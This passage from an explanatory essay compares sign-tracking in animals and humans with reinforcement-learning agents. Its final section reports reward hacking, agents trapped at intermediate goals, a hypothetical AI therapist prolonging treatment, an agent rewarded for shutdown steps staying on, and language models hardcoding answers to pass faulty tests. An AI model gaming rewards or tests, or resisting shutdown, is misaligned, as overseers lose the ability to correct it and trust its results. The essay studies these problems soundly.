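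Unreliability doesn't always strengthen responding to a cue. When Wessells lit two keys at once, his pigeons preferred the key that had been the more reliable signal. Pigeons also stop pecking a light if food is just as likely without it. Uncertainty may strengthen responding only when the cue still makes food more likely and the animal has no better signal to go to.

One of several explanations Heck and colleagues give is that the animal never finishes learning, so dopamine stays high. In the example above, each pellet that arrives is better than expected by about 0.5, whereas a pellet that always comes is hardly a surprise. But each missing pellet is worse than expected by the same amount, so the errors cancel out and the lever's value stays near 0.5. The explanation therefore requires the repeated bursts of dopamine to do something besides correct the stored value, such as adding to the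 lever's attraction directly. That would favour the incentive-salience hypothesis.

Another explanation, from Patrick Anselme, is that unreliable food activates the body's stress and arousal systems, and the animal puts in more effort to improve its chances. A bird that finds food under one leaf in five has to turn over more leaves. The extra effort gains a rat nothing in the lever experiment, but the tendency could have evolved where such effort usually brought more food. A third proposal is that animals investigate uncertain cues to learn more about them. This is plausible for a foraging animal, although a rat can't learn whether a pellet will come by gnawing the lever.

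The increase in responding can also persist after the food becomes more reliable. Heck and colleagues cite experiments by Crawford and others in 1985 and by Mike Robinson and others in 2014. Neither surprise nor curiosity explains this well, because a rat that now gets a pellet every time has little left to be surprised by or to find out. Heck and colleagues describe the possibility that early exposure to uncertainty *sensitizes* the animal, meaning that it lastingly strengthens the brain's response to reward cues, as repeated drug use can. A simpler possibility is that the rats had got used to gnawing hard and had no reason to stop.

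### Slow to change, or independent?

Cinotti and colleagues object to the assumption that a model-free response is insensitive to the reward. Researchers often make this assumption after taking a response's persistence after devaluation as proof that it is model-free. But a model-free learner keeps correcting its values from experience, so it will adjust to a devalued reward once it meets the cue and the reward together again. Cinotti and colleagues see no reason why it should fail to do so in a task this simple, with one cue and one food.

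A short test therefore can't distinguish a value that changes slowly from one that no longer depends on the food. With the same learning rule, each presentation without food removes a fixed share of the lever's remaining value:

value after n presentations = starting value × (1 − α)ⁿ

| Presentations without food | Value left if α = 0.2 | Value left if α = 0.03 | Value left if it no longer depends on food |
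|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 74% | 100% |
| 25 | 0.4% | 47% | 100% |
| 100 | 0% | 5% | 100% |

Cinotti and colleagues gave their simulated rats a learning rate of 0.03. A rat that learned this slowly would keep most of its interest in the lever through a ten-trial test but would have little left after 100 trials. The devaluation experiments used 5 to 25 presentations, so they were too short to distinguish a slow learner from a rat whose attraction to the lever would never fade.

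Sign-trackers do lose interest in the cue when the food stops, which favours the explanation that they are slow learners. A 2026 modelling study by Degni and others, cited by Heck and colleagues, provides some direct evidence of slow updating. In a Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer task, sign-trackers revised the value of the cues more slowly than others did, but did not differ in how much weight they gave those values when choosing what to do.

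But slow updating cannot be the whole explanation. In the rats that Duffer and colleagues had made ill in the training chamber, the lever's effect on the accumbens had already shrunk within the first five presentations. The lever had never appeared together with the spoiled food, so nothing would have changed its stored value. Slow updating also cannot explain why rats approached the salt lever as soon as they needed sodium. In both cases, what the rats knew about the reward changed the lever's pull at once.

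A sign-tracker therefore probably has both a stored value for the lever and some knowledge of what follows it, and the test conditions affect which has more influence. This account fits the results partly because it could fit almost any result. Researchers could test it more rigorously by separately varying where the rats are made ill, how many times they are made ill and how much training they get, then observing them over a few hundred lever presentations without food.

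The evidence supports the three meanings of "wanted in itself" to different degrees. Animals clearly approach a cue when approaching gains them nothing, since some do so even when they lose food by doing so. They will also work for a cue that no reward follows, but their responding fades once the food stops, which suggests that the cue must occasionally be paired with food again to keep its value. The strongest meaning, that the cue keeps its pull after the reward has lost its value, holds for some rats, under some conditions, for the length of a short test. Slow updating of the cue's value explains that persistence just as well as true independence from the reward does, and it also explains the fading.

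The after-effect of unreliable food is harder to explain as slow updating. A rat that slowly revised its estimate of an unreliable lever would, if anything, value the lever less than a rat that had always received a pellet. Some animals instead respond more, even after the food has become reliable. This is the best evidence so far that a cue's pull can exceed what its history of reward would justify.

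## Drug cues and sign-tracking in people

In 1993 Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed that in addiction, drugs widen the gap between how attractive a cue is and how good the reward is. They called this the *incentive-sensitization theory*.

The theory builds on the discovery in the 1980s that some effects of amphetamine and cocaine grow stronger with repeated use, especially when there are gaps between doses. Until then, researchers had mainly studied *tolerance*, in which a drug's effect weakens. After repeated doses, rats became more active in response to the drug, and it released more dopamine in their brains. This *sensitization* can last for months or years after the last dose. Some individuals are much more prone to it than others.

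If dopamine produces wanting, sensitization should make drug cues more compelling without making the drug more enjoyable. Addiction does not fit the idea that dopamine produces pleasure, because sensitized users would then enjoy each dose more and could take less. Robinson and Berridge think a sensitized dopamine system overreacts in bursts when a person encounters a drug cue or vividly imagines taking the drug, and that it overreacts more strongly under stress. This could explain why people relapse long after withdrawal has ended.

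The theory does not require liking to fall. A graph in the 1993 paper showed it declining, and Robinson and Berridge accept some of the blame for critics taking this as a central claim. They see little evidence that liking usually declines. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder said they wanted alcohol more over time, while their liking stayed high and stable. This fits the theory, although such reports measure conscious desire, which is only an indirect measure of the wanting that a cue triggers.

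Patients with Parkinson's disease provide more direct evidence about dopamine. Up to 45% of those who take drugs that directly stimulate certain dopamine receptors develop strong new urges, which can lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or binge eating. Others crave L-DOPA and take far more than prescribed, without necessarily liking it more than other patients do. Among these patients, those whose brains released more dopamine in response to L-DOPA reported wanting it more, but not liking it more. Because the patients were still taking their medicine, this is better evidence that dopamine can create urges than that the urges continue after patients stop taking the drug.

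Users can relapse after months without the drug, which theories based on the distress of withdrawal poorly explain. They also keep finding new ways to raise money and locate a seller, which is hard to explain as habit. Robinson and Berridge accept that withdrawal, weakened self-control and social pressure all contribute to drug use. Their theory is about the minority of users who can't stop despite wanting to. For example, only 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted.

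Researchers dispute whether the theory applies to heroin and other opioids. Two brain-imaging studies gave heroin or a similar drug to people who were dependent on heroin and found no increase in dopamine release. Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, reply that these people had taken methadone, an opioid used in treatment, only 24 hours earlier, so tolerance could have hidden sensitization. In another study, morphine changed the imaging signal by 8–9% in former opioid users who were not dependent. This suggests a large rise in dopamine, since a 10% change in the signal takes roughly a fivefold rise.

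Robinson and Berridge also argue that sensitization may not show up in a hospital, because users have never taken the drug there. Animal experiments support both replies, but the replies make the theory hard to refute, since any negative result can be attributed to recent drug use or unfamiliar surroundings. Scanning the same people again after several weeks without opioids would be a fairer test.

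### Testing rats before they receive a drug

If drug users respond strongly to drug cues, the drug may have changed them or they may have been different from the start. Experimenters can separate these possibilities in rats by testing the animals with a lever and food pellets before giving them the drug. Rats that gnaw the food lever (sign-trackers) later approach a light paired with cocaine more readily than goal-trackers do, and work harder to see it. In *Implementations of Sign- and Goal-Tracking Behavior in Humans*, Heck, Durieux and colleagues also cite evidence that sign-trackers take more of a drug when they can give it to themselves and are more prone to relapse.

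The same pattern appears with remifentanil, a fast-acting opioid. After sorting rats with the food test, experimenters removed the lever and the food cup, then switched on a light for ten seconds each time a dose entered the rat's vein. Both groups learned to turn towards the light at similar rates. But sign-trackers were more likely to rear up and bring their noses within a centimetre of it, and in a later 40-minute test they made more nose pokes to switch it on.

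In the remifentanil experiment, goal-trackers had no food cup or other place of reward to visit, so a competing attraction cannot explain why they stayed away from the light. In the salt experiment, however, goal-trackers approached the lever as readily as sign-trackers did. The results might conflict because the rats in the salt experiment urgently needed sodium, or because there were few of them.

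Goal-trackers respond more than sign-trackers to some other drug cues. In 2014 Benjamin Saunders, Terry Robinson and others let rats take cocaine in one chamber, then withheld it in another until they stopped seeking it. Returning to the first chamber revived drug-seeking more in goal-trackers. In 2017 Kyle Pitchers and others reported the same difference for a signal that cocaine was available. The food test therefore seems to predict which kind of cue will revive a rat's drug-seeking, but is a poorer guide to how vulnerable the rat is overall.

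### Hands, eyes and slowed search

Some researchers have tested people with something close to the rats' lever. Of four such studies from the 1970s and 1980s, only one found clear evidence that people responded to a cue because it came before a reward. Two early studies tested children with a "clown box" that delivered rewards through the clown's mouth. Four recent studies used levers or buttons that people could touch. Two identified both sign-trackers and goal-trackers, but in the other two, both with children or pre-adolescents, very few participants goal-tracked.

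Adults may hold back because they have learned not to touch things that aren't theirs. Most researchers therefore record where people look. A picture appears in one part of a screen for a few seconds, and a reward then appears in another part. A common score is:

gaze index = (time on cue − time on place of reward) / (time on cue + time on place of reward + time elsewhere)

Someone who looks at the cue for 3.4 of 4 seconds, at the place of reward for 0.4 and elsewhere for 0.2 scores (3.4 − 0.4) / 4, or 0.75. The index runs from −1 to +1, like the rats' score.

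Another method measures how much a reward cue slows a visual search. Participants find a diamond among circles and report the direction of a line inside it. One circle is coloured, and its colour signals whether a quick answer will earn a large or a small reward. Looking at this circle never helps, but participants answer more slowly when its colour signals the large reward. In one study, the slowing continued after the rewards had stopped.

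In some versions of the task, glancing at the coloured circle cancels the reward, as in an omission schedule. People still glance at it, even after the experimenters explain the rule. But Daniel Pearson and Mike Le Pelley later concluded that losing the reward can weaken this tendency, much as losing grain makes pigeons peck less. The search task has no separate place where the reward is delivered, so it can measure how distracting a cue is but cannot identify goal-trackers.

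### How people update the value of a cue

Daniel Schad and others (2020) tested whether human sign-trackers and goal-trackers learn differently. They showed 129 men five pictures, each paired with a tone and followed by its own fixed result, from losing two euros to winning two. They classified the third of the men whose gaze was drawn most to valuable pictures as sign-trackers, and the third with the opposite tendency as goal-trackers.

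Brain scans showed a reward prediction error signal in the sign-trackers but no detectable one in the goal-trackers. Goal-trackers had a stronger signal of surprise about *which* result followed a picture, regardless of the result's value, as expected from model-based learning. This matches the proposed difference between sign-tracking and goal-tracking rats.

The groups differed less clearly in their eye movements. A model in which gaze depended on uncertainty about the result fitted the goal-trackers better than one in which it depended on the picture's stored value. For sign-trackers, neither model clearly fitted better. When the researchers combined the two models, uncertainty had an average weight of 0.84 in goal-trackers and 0.48 in sign-trackers, so sign-trackers' gaze seemed to depend about equally on uncertainty and value. According to Heck and colleagues, the same team later replicated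 the difference in learning in patients recovering from alcohol dependence, but not in healthy volunteers.

Degni, Mattioni and colleagues (2026), in *Reduced Pavlovian value updating alters decision-making in sign-trackers*, studied whether cues lead people to make worse choices. The 60 participants, who had not eaten for three hours, played for snacks. They first learned that two abstract pictures each usually came before a different snack, and that a third came before nothing. The pictures appeared in the upper window of an on-screen slot machine and the snacks in the lower one.

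The participants then learned to choose between two levers. One lever had a 70% chance of producing the first snack, and the other had a 30% chance of producing the second. If a lever was due to produce a snack but the participant chose the other one, the snack stayed available until they chose that lever. The best strategy was therefore to choose the 70% lever about 70% of the time. Both groups learned to favour the 70% lever.

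In the last phase, the pictures appeared while people chose a lever, but did not affect which lever was rewarded. At first, the picture for the second snack led both groups to choose the poorer lever more often. Goal-trackers soon returned to the better strategy, while sign-trackers kept choosing the poorer lever too often.

Degni and colleagues compared 11 models of these choices. In the best one, a participant values each lever by combining what they have learned from choosing it with what the picture suggests:

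value of lever = (1 − ω) × value learned from choosing it + ω × value of the picture for that snack

After each choice, the participant corrects the picture's value by a fraction of the prediction error, as in the learning rule for rats. The weight ω also changes with experience. Sign-trackers could therefore have made worse choices either because they gave the picture more weight or because they were slow to correct its value.

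The data favoured the explanation that both groups started with equal weights but sign-trackers corrected more slowly. They favoured this by about 95 to 1 over the explanation that sign-trackers started with a greater weight and corrected at the same rate, and by about 8 to 1 over a difference in both. In the fitted model, the picture's values for the two snacks began to overlap after about five presentations in goal-trackers and ten in sign-trackers. But the evidence on whether the groups' average weights differed over the whole phase was almost evenly balanced, so sign-trackers may also have relied more on the pictures as the phase went on.

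Calling half of these people goal-trackers is also misleading. Degni and colleagues split the sample in half by gaze index, which averaged 0.88 for sign-trackers and 0.35 for goal-trackers. Both groups therefore looked mostly at the cue, and a rat with a score of 0.35 would count as an intermediate. The study compares people who looked almost only at the cue with people who sometimes looked at the reward location too.

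### Alcohol and sex differences

If sign-tracking in people resembles sign-tracking in rats, it should predict problems with drugs or alcohol. In *Sign Tracking and Alcohol Consumption*, Heck, Simon and colleagues tested 106 adults who drank at least occasionally. A patterned blue rectangle appeared on a screen for three seconds and was usually followed by a virtual coin elsewhere on the screen. The sign-trackers averaged 5.4 on a 12-point scale of alcohol consumption, compared with 4.1 for the goal-trackers (P = 0.03). The groups did not differ on the study's other measures of drinking or personality.

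The team then repeated nearly the same task with 159 people and found no reliable difference in drinking between the groups (Heck, Lesenfants and colleagues, 2026, *Human sign-tracking and its relationship with attentional biases for alcohol*). The correlation between the gaze score and alcohol consumption was −0.06. Sign-trackers were slightly more likely than intermediates to look first at a picture of alcohol shown beside a neutral one, but they did not differ reliably from goal-trackers. They also did not spend more time looking at the alcohol pictures.

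Sign-trackers made up only 14% of the sample in the second study, compared with 33% in the first, so the second study could have missed a small difference in drinking. The share may have been lower because people in the first study could win a €20 voucher in a prize draw, while those in the second collected only virtual coins and badges. If removing one small prize can change the proportions this much, a single session with this task is a poor measure of a lasting trait.

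Albertella, Liu, Schad, Watson and their colleagues have also looked for links with alcohol, as the scoping review by Heck and colleagues describes.

| Study | Participants | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albertella and others, 2021 | People trying to go a month without alcohol | Slowed search | People more distracted by reward cues failed more often |
| Liu and others, 2021 | General population | Slowed search | No direct link with alcohol use |
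| Watson and others, 2024 | People seeking treatment for problem drinking | Slowed search | More distraction in people with worse problems; it also predicted relapse within three months |
| Schad and others, 2023 | Patients recently detoxified from alcohol, and healthy volunteers | Gaze | Patients did not sign-track more; goal-trackers relapsed more |
| Heck and colleagues, 2025 | 106 drinkers | Gaze | Sign-trackers drank more than goal-trackers |
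| Heck and colleagues, 2026 | 159 drinkers | Gaze | No reliable difference in drinking |

Slowed search has the better record in this table, perhaps partly because it also measures how well people can ignore a distraction, which could itself affect drinking. In another study, students who were more distracted by reward cues used more illegal drugs only if they also had poor cognitive control. The gaze studies provide little support for using sign-tracking to identify people at risk, and the relapse result in patients is evidence against it.

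Evidence of a sex difference in people is also weak. Degni and Garofalo reported a modest difference in gaze. In the first alcohol study by Heck and colleagues, 26 of the 71 women (37%) and 9 of the 34 men (26%) were sign-trackers, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance in a sample this small. Schad's 2020 study included no women.

The scoping review by Heck and colleagues shows how hard these results are to combine. It covers 48 studies according to its abstract, but 46 according to its results section. The studies use different tasks and rewards, including food, money and points with no cash value. Researchers classified people as sign-trackers for looking at a cue in some studies, for responding slowly in others, and for their brain response to pictures of food in others. Many studies that measured something similar did not use the term.

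### Does looking at a cue mean wanting it?

Research on rats gives reason to doubt that looking at a cue shows wanting. Goal-trackers turn towards a cue without approaching it, and so do sign-trackers when a drug blocks dopamine in the accumbens core, whether the cue signals food or an opioid. A person's glance may be more like this turn of the head than like approach. Degni and colleagues ignored the first second of each presentation to exclude such reactions, but people may keep looking at a picture for reasons other than wanting.

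Degni and colleagues' figures suggest that the sign-trackers' gaze depended little on whether a picture signalled a snack. Their gaze index was only about 0.02 higher for pictures that did than for the picture that signalled nothing, a difference that could easily be chance. The goal-trackers' gaze clearly changed when a reward was coming, with an index about 0.1 lower for the snack pictures. The difference between the groups does show that the gaze score reflects reward, as Degni and colleagues argue, but mostly because the goal-trackers looked towards the place where the snack would appear.

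Pupil size gives some support to the idea that sign-trackers found the cues more motivating. Their pupils responded differently to pictures that signalled a snack than to the picture that signalled nothing, while the goal-trackers' pupils did not. But both groups' liking for the snack pictures grew by similar amounts, and pupils also widen when people are alert or uncertain. The search task is stronger evidence that a cue's link with reward matters, because people look at the cue even when this loses them the reward. But these glances are often very fast and could be learned reflexes of attention.

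Few studies have checked whether people who look at a cue also approach it. One found that people who looked at a lever more also tended to press it more, but the correlation was not statistically reliable. Another found that touching a lever, standing near it and turning the head towards it agreed better in children. When Margaret Wardle and others repeatedly paired a picture with people's favourite snack, they detected bodily responses to the picture but no significant approach. Their measures of the picture's appeal did not correlate strongly with each other.

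*When cues take the wheel* concludes that researchers usually have to infer human sign-tracking from indirect measures such as gaze, because people rarely approach the cue. A human version of the nose-poke test would be more direct. After the rewards stopped, participants would press a key to bring back either the old reward cue or an equally familiar picture that had never signalled anything. If those who had looked longest at the cue also pressed most to see it, their gaze would be much better evidence of wanting.

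## Whether proxies and intermediate states gain pull in artificial agents

The rule that explains how a lever gains value is also used to train many computer programs. In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an *agent* acts in an environment, such as a video game, and receives numbers called rewards. It adjusts its behaviour to increase their total. The *reward function* assigns the numbers, and the *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions.

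An agent usually has to pass through other states before it reaches the outcome its designers care about, as a rat sees the lever before it eats. An intermediate state can attract the agent for several reasons, which are easy to confuse because the behaviour looks the same.

### Three ways a state can attract an agent

Suppose an agent in a maze needs a key to open a door, and the reward is behind the door.

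The agent may go to the key because its estimate of the key's value is high. Temporal-difference learning produces such an estimate whenever reward reliably follows the key. The agent's approach then resembles a rat's approach to a lever that is still followed by food. But a high estimate gives the agent no reason to linger. If using the key brings a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, using it now is worth 1 and waiting one step first is worth 0.9. An agent that has learned this picks up the key and uses it without waiting. For the same reason, models of sign-tracking need something extra to make a simulated rat gnaw the lever.

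Alternatively, the reward function may give the agent points for picking up the key, which designers often do to speed up learning. The nearest animal result is conditioned reinforcement, in which a rat pokes its nose into a hole just to see the lever. The rat gradually stops if food never follows, but the agent keeps getting points for the key whether or not it opens the door, so it gets no signal that the key has become useless.

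Finally, the policy may take the agent to the key even where the key earns no points and does not help it reach the reward. This resembles a rat that still goes to the lever after the food has made it ill, or a pigeon that keeps pecking even though each peck loses it grain. The pigeon is the more surprising case because it could learn from every lost meal, whereas experimenters usually stop an agent's learning before they test it.

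| Why the agent goes to the key | Closest animal result | If the final reward stops and the agent keeps learning |
|---|---|---|
| Its estimate of the key's value is high | Approach to a cue that still comes before food | The estimate falls, as in extinction |
| The reward function gives points for the key | Working to see a cue | The points continue, and so does the behaviour |
| Its policy leads there although nothing follows | Approach after devaluation, or on an omission schedule | The behaviour lasts until the agent relearns |

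### How a slightly wrong reward can trap an agent

Giving an agent points for a useful step can do harm, even when the agent has to take that step anyway. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives an example with only three states.

The agent starts in the *common state*, where the reward is 0. When it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability, ε, at each step, so it usually waits a long time. It then reaches the *instrumental goal*, where the reward is −1 for each step and the agent can stay or move on. If it moves on, it reaches the *terminal goal* and receives a large reward, M. It then returns to the common state.

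With ε = 1/100 and M = 100, an average round trip lasts 100 + 1 + 1 = 102 steps and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 per step, which is the most any policy can earn. The worst policy is to go to the instrumental goal and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

Suppose the designer makes one mistake and gives the instrumental goal a small positive reward. The agent does whatever earns the highest average reward under the values the designer set.

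| Designer's reward for each step at the instrumental goal | Designer's average for round trips | Designer's average for staying | What the agent does | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (correct) | 0.97 | −1 | Makes round trips | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.9 | Makes round trips | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1 | Stays | −1 |
| 5 | 1.03 | 5 | Stays | −1 |

The behaviour flips when the designer's reward for the instrumental goal reaches about 1% of the reward for the terminal goal. The terminal goal is worth 100 but comes with a wait of about 100 steps, so it averages roughly 1 per step. The agent therefore earns more by staying in any state that gives more than 1 at every step.

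Marklund and colleagues are interested in one particular mistake, which is to mix up a state's reward with its value:

designer's reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

In the example, an agent at the instrumental goal has already finished a 100-step wait, with each step worth 0.97 on average. Being there is therefore worth about 97 more than being in the common state, even though the reward there is −1. If the designer's reward is 97% true reward and 3% value, the reward at the instrumental goal is 0.97 × (−1) + 0.03 × 97 = 1.94, which is enough to trap the agent. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value, however small, has this effect once M is large enough and ε is small enough.

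#### Learning rewards from people's choices

The mistake is easy to make because people naturally judge a situation by where it leads. Developers often have people compare two short clips of an agent's behaviour and then fit a reward function to their choices. The usual method assumes that a person adds up the rewards within each clip:

chance of choosing clip A = 1 / (1 + e^−(total for A − total for B))

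Someone comparing two clips of a treasure hunt will probably prefer the one in which the player moves towards the treasure, even if neither player reaches it. Marklund and colleagues therefore assume that people score a clip by its rewards plus the value of its final state. Under this assumption, when the method is fitted to unlimited comparisons between single moves, it learns each state's value and treats it as the reward. The agent in the three-state example gets trapped even if the terminal goal is worth only slightly more than 1. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value.

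In *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) describes a possible remedy, which is to assume from the start that people's choices reflect both and to estimate each separately. This should help, but the three-state example suggests that a small remaining error could still matter.

Borja Ibarz and others trained an agent to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* using rewards learned from people's judgements. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Finishing the level would have ended the game and any chance of further reward.

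Marklund and colleagues expect trouble when an agent can't often return to the states with high reward but can easily stay in or return to a state that has high value and low reward. They imagine an AI therapist for people who compulsively wash their hands. The therapist earns reward each time a patient holds off washing for a minute, which is a normal early step in treatment. A cured patient stops coming, so the therapist could earn more by repeating the one-minute exercise forever. In another of their examples, people want an agent to shut down and reward it for steps in that direction, which gives it a reason to stay on and keep taking those steps.

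These last two cases are hypothetical, and the proof covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues also say that real reward functions are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. The ladder shows that the problem can occur in a trained agent, but not how common it is.

Unlike a sign-tracking rat, the trapped agent has correctly learned which behaviour earns the most reward. More training would only make it stay more reliably, so the designers have to change the reward to fix the problem.

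### A bonus that makes circling pointless

Designers sometimes have to reward intermediate steps, because an agent rewarded only at the end may never find the reward. This is called *reward shaping*. In an early case where it went wrong, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving closer to a goal, and the cyclist learned to ride in circles around the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of reward shaping to the form of the bonus, and found a form that avoids them. The designer first gives every state a number called its *potential*, for example a higher number for squares nearer the goal. Each step then earns:

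bonus = γ × potential of new state − potential of old state

Here γ is the discount factor, as in the models of the lever. To see why circling gains nothing, write Φ₀ for the potential of the starting state, Φ₁ for the next, and so on, and discount each bonus by when it arrives:

first step: γΦ₁ − Φ₀

second step: γ²Φ₂ − γΦ₁

third step: γ³Φ₃ − γ²Φ₂

The agent gains γΦ₁ on the first step and loses it on the second, where it also gains γ²Φ₂, which it loses on the third. The total bonus for a route of any length is therefore the discounted potential of the last state minus the potential of the first. If the designer sets the potential of every final state to 0, each completed route earns a total bonus of −Φ₀. The total for an agent that never finishes also approaches −Φ₀, because discounting shrinks the potential of its latest state towards 0.

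Suppose an agent starts on a far square with a potential of 2. A near square with a potential of 3 lies between it and the goal, and the discount factor is 0.9. The table compares the potential-based bonus with a simpler one that gives 1 point for each step closer and subtracts nothing for moving back.

| What the agent does | Total potential-based bonus | Total bonus for steps closer |
|---|---|---|
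| Goes straight to the goal | 0.7 − 2.7 = −2 | 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 |
| Moves between the far and near squares for ever | −2 | 5.3 |

The two behaviours differ only in the reward at the goal when the bonus is potential-based. With the simpler bonus, the agent earns more by never reaching the goal, unless the reward there is large enough to make up the difference.

The agent can't increase its total by looping, but single steps around a loop can earn a positive bonus, as the first step here does. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that it is therefore too strong to say that a loop earns no bonus, as people sometimes do when summarising this result.

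Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, a bonus of any other form may change which policy is best. Designers still use other forms. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) tested reward functions written by language models and notes that they are not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. A bonus that an agent can collect only once can't build up, though it may still change which route the agent prefers. A bonus on every step can give the agent a reason to put off finishing.

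Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that an agent given a potential-based bonus learns in the same way as one that gets no bonus but starts with the potentials added to its value estimates. This helps explain why the potential-based form is safe, since the bonus works like a first guess about which states are good, and experience can correct it. Experience can't correct ordinary points for picking up a key, because they are part of what the agent is trying to maximise.

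#### Testing the bonuses on neural networks

In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) compared the two kinds of bonus in 160 training runs. Their agents had to cross a 9-by-9 grid to a goal through a gap in either a wall or a strip of lava, and entering the lava ended the attempt. Each agent saw only a small area around it and had no memory. An attempt lasted at most 324 steps.

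In 20 runs, the agent got a bonus for every step that reduced its straight-line distance to the goal and lost nothing for moving away. None of these agents learned the task, and they moved in loops in almost every test. Moving back and forth between two squares took six actions, including the turns, and was worth about as much as reaching the goal. When an attempt ran out of time, the agent had collected a total bonus of 11.0–11.5, compared with 2.05–2.50 for agents with a potential-based bonus that used the same distances. Since only the form of the bonus differed, this is good evidence that the form caused the looping.

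Potential-based bonuses are guaranteed not to change which policy is best, but an agent still has to learn that policy. In the lava task, the potential was −1 at the start and rose to 0 at the goal. Lava also ended the attempt, so its potential was also 0. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava therefore earned a bonus of about +0.5, while the best step forward earned about +0.12. Over a whole attempt, dying earned no more bonus than succeeding, but a new agent had not yet learned this. With the larger field of view, agents with the bonus died in 53% of early attempts, compared with 23% for agents without it.

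Some agents also went in circles when, in theory, they had nothing to gain by it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar gave ten agents with a smaller field of view a potential based on the shortest route around the wall. Three of them looped and never learned, although all ten agents without a bonus did learn. The bonus was slightly positive even when an agent stood still, which might have explained the failures, but two out of ten agents still failed after the potentials were shifted so that standing still was penalized. A looping agent may therefore have just failed to learn, rather than found a way to exploit its reward function.

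### Running past the coin

The looping agents with the simple bonus were doing what their reward function encouraged, but an agent can also pursue something that its reward function never rewarded. In the classic example, from 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a game where the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. Only the coin gave a reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters put the coin somewhere else, the agents often ran past it to the end. They still jumped over obstacles competently, so the change had not simply confused them.

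In another of the team's games, the agents needed keys to open chests, and only opening a chest gave a reward. Keys were scarce during training. When the experimenters provided more keys than chests, the agents collected keys they couldn't use. This is closer to sign-tracking, because a key had been a step toward the reward, whereas the end of the level had only been where the coin was.

Neither result shows that the agents preferred the proxy to the reward. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agents could not learn which of the two earned the reward. Pigeons in the long box could learn what earned them food on every trial, and they still went to the light. An agent would match the pigeons if it kept running past the coin after long training with the coin in other places.

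### What trained agents come to want

If training can leave an agent pursuing something other than its reward, it would be useful to predict what that will be. AI safety researchers disagree about the answer. When they say an agent "wants" something, they generally mean that it reliably acts to bring that thing about, not that it feels anything.

#### Reward as a shaping force

Alex Turner argues that reward shapes an agent without becoming its goal. Suppose a robot gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin. The training algorithm strengthens the computations that led to the reward, which were about rubbish and bins. The robot may later find out that a person presses a button to deliver the reward. But thinking about the button has never led to reward, so the robot has no motive to seize it.

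Turner also rejects the argument that selecting agents for high reward must produce agents that aim for reward. If the goal is always the only red object in sight, training favours going to red objects as strongly as getting rewards. Evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, but most animals do not aim to do that.

Critics reply that during training, what earns the robot reward will sometimes differ from what completes its task. An agent that understands how it is trained could then earn more by aiming for the reward, and training would favour that aim. Turner's position is strongest when agents seldom encounter such cases. It is weaker for language models, as Turner has acknowledged, because they learn about reward and training from text before reinforcement learning begins. They may therefore already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen.

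#### Wanting what came just before

Steven Byrnes, who studies how an AI that learned like a brain might acquire its motives, makes a claim closer to sign-tracking. He argues that an agent tends to want noticeable things in the world that came just before the reward. If reward arrives whenever someone presses a big red button, the agent will probably come to want the button pressed. It won't necessarily want to open the wall and connect the wires behind the button, even though this would produce the same reward.

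Byrnes gives two reasons. First, when a reward arrives, whatever the agent is thinking about gets the credit. Second, the button is the first thing the agent learns to use as a good predictor of the reward. After that, little prediction error is left, so other things that would predict the reward equally well gain almost nothing.

Byrnes thinks that means turn into ends the same way in people. Someone takes out a phone to read messages, and after enough repetitions takes it out for no reason. On this account, the brain does not keep separate lists of things that are good in themselves and things that are merely useful.

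A cleverer agent might see past the button to the wire, and a still cleverer one past the wire to the reward signal, but Byrnes argues that understanding the wire is not enough to make an agent want it. The agent decides whether to try the wire using its current values, which favour the button. It would start to want the wire only after trying it, much as a person can understand how cocaine works without craving it. This answer is reasonable for an agent that learns only from its own experience, but it offers little protection if the agent ever does try the wire.

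#### Seeking reward or something close to it

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from an AI safety organisation, takes the possibility of reward-seeking agents more seriously. Its argument is that aiming for reward is a simple goal that works in every training task, so training might well produce it. But other goals would work equally well:

- An agent might seek high reward for the whole *episode*, the set of actions that share a reward.
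- It might seek a high *return* for each single action, meaning the discounted sum of the rewards that come after it.
- It might seek whatever gets it deployed or keeps its influence over how the AI behaves in use, even at the cost of reward.

Developers often train language models with a single reward at the end of an episode. The return for every action then equals the episode's reward, so during training an agent that cares about return behaves exactly like one that cares about reward. The two might behave differently only in new circumstances.

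The essay proposes what it calls an honest test for reward-seeking. Developers would truthfully offer an AI control over its own training in a sealed-off copy and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. The AI might not believe the offer. Training against such warning signs could also backfire by favouring influence-seeking agents, which are harder to notice.

Redwood Research is far from certain that agents of this kind will arise, but says that some current models show signs of something like reward-seeking. Those signs are hard to interpret, because a model that tries to score well on a task, or to avoid being caught, may behave much like one that seeks reward.

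The essay treats unintended habits as a separate problem. A model may learn, for example, to write the expected answer into a program so that it passes a faulty test. This habit is a closer parallel to sign-tracking than pure reward-seeking is, because passing the test usually went together with solving the problem. A pure reward-seeker is more like an extreme goal-tracker, since it would drop the test as soon as another route led to more reward.

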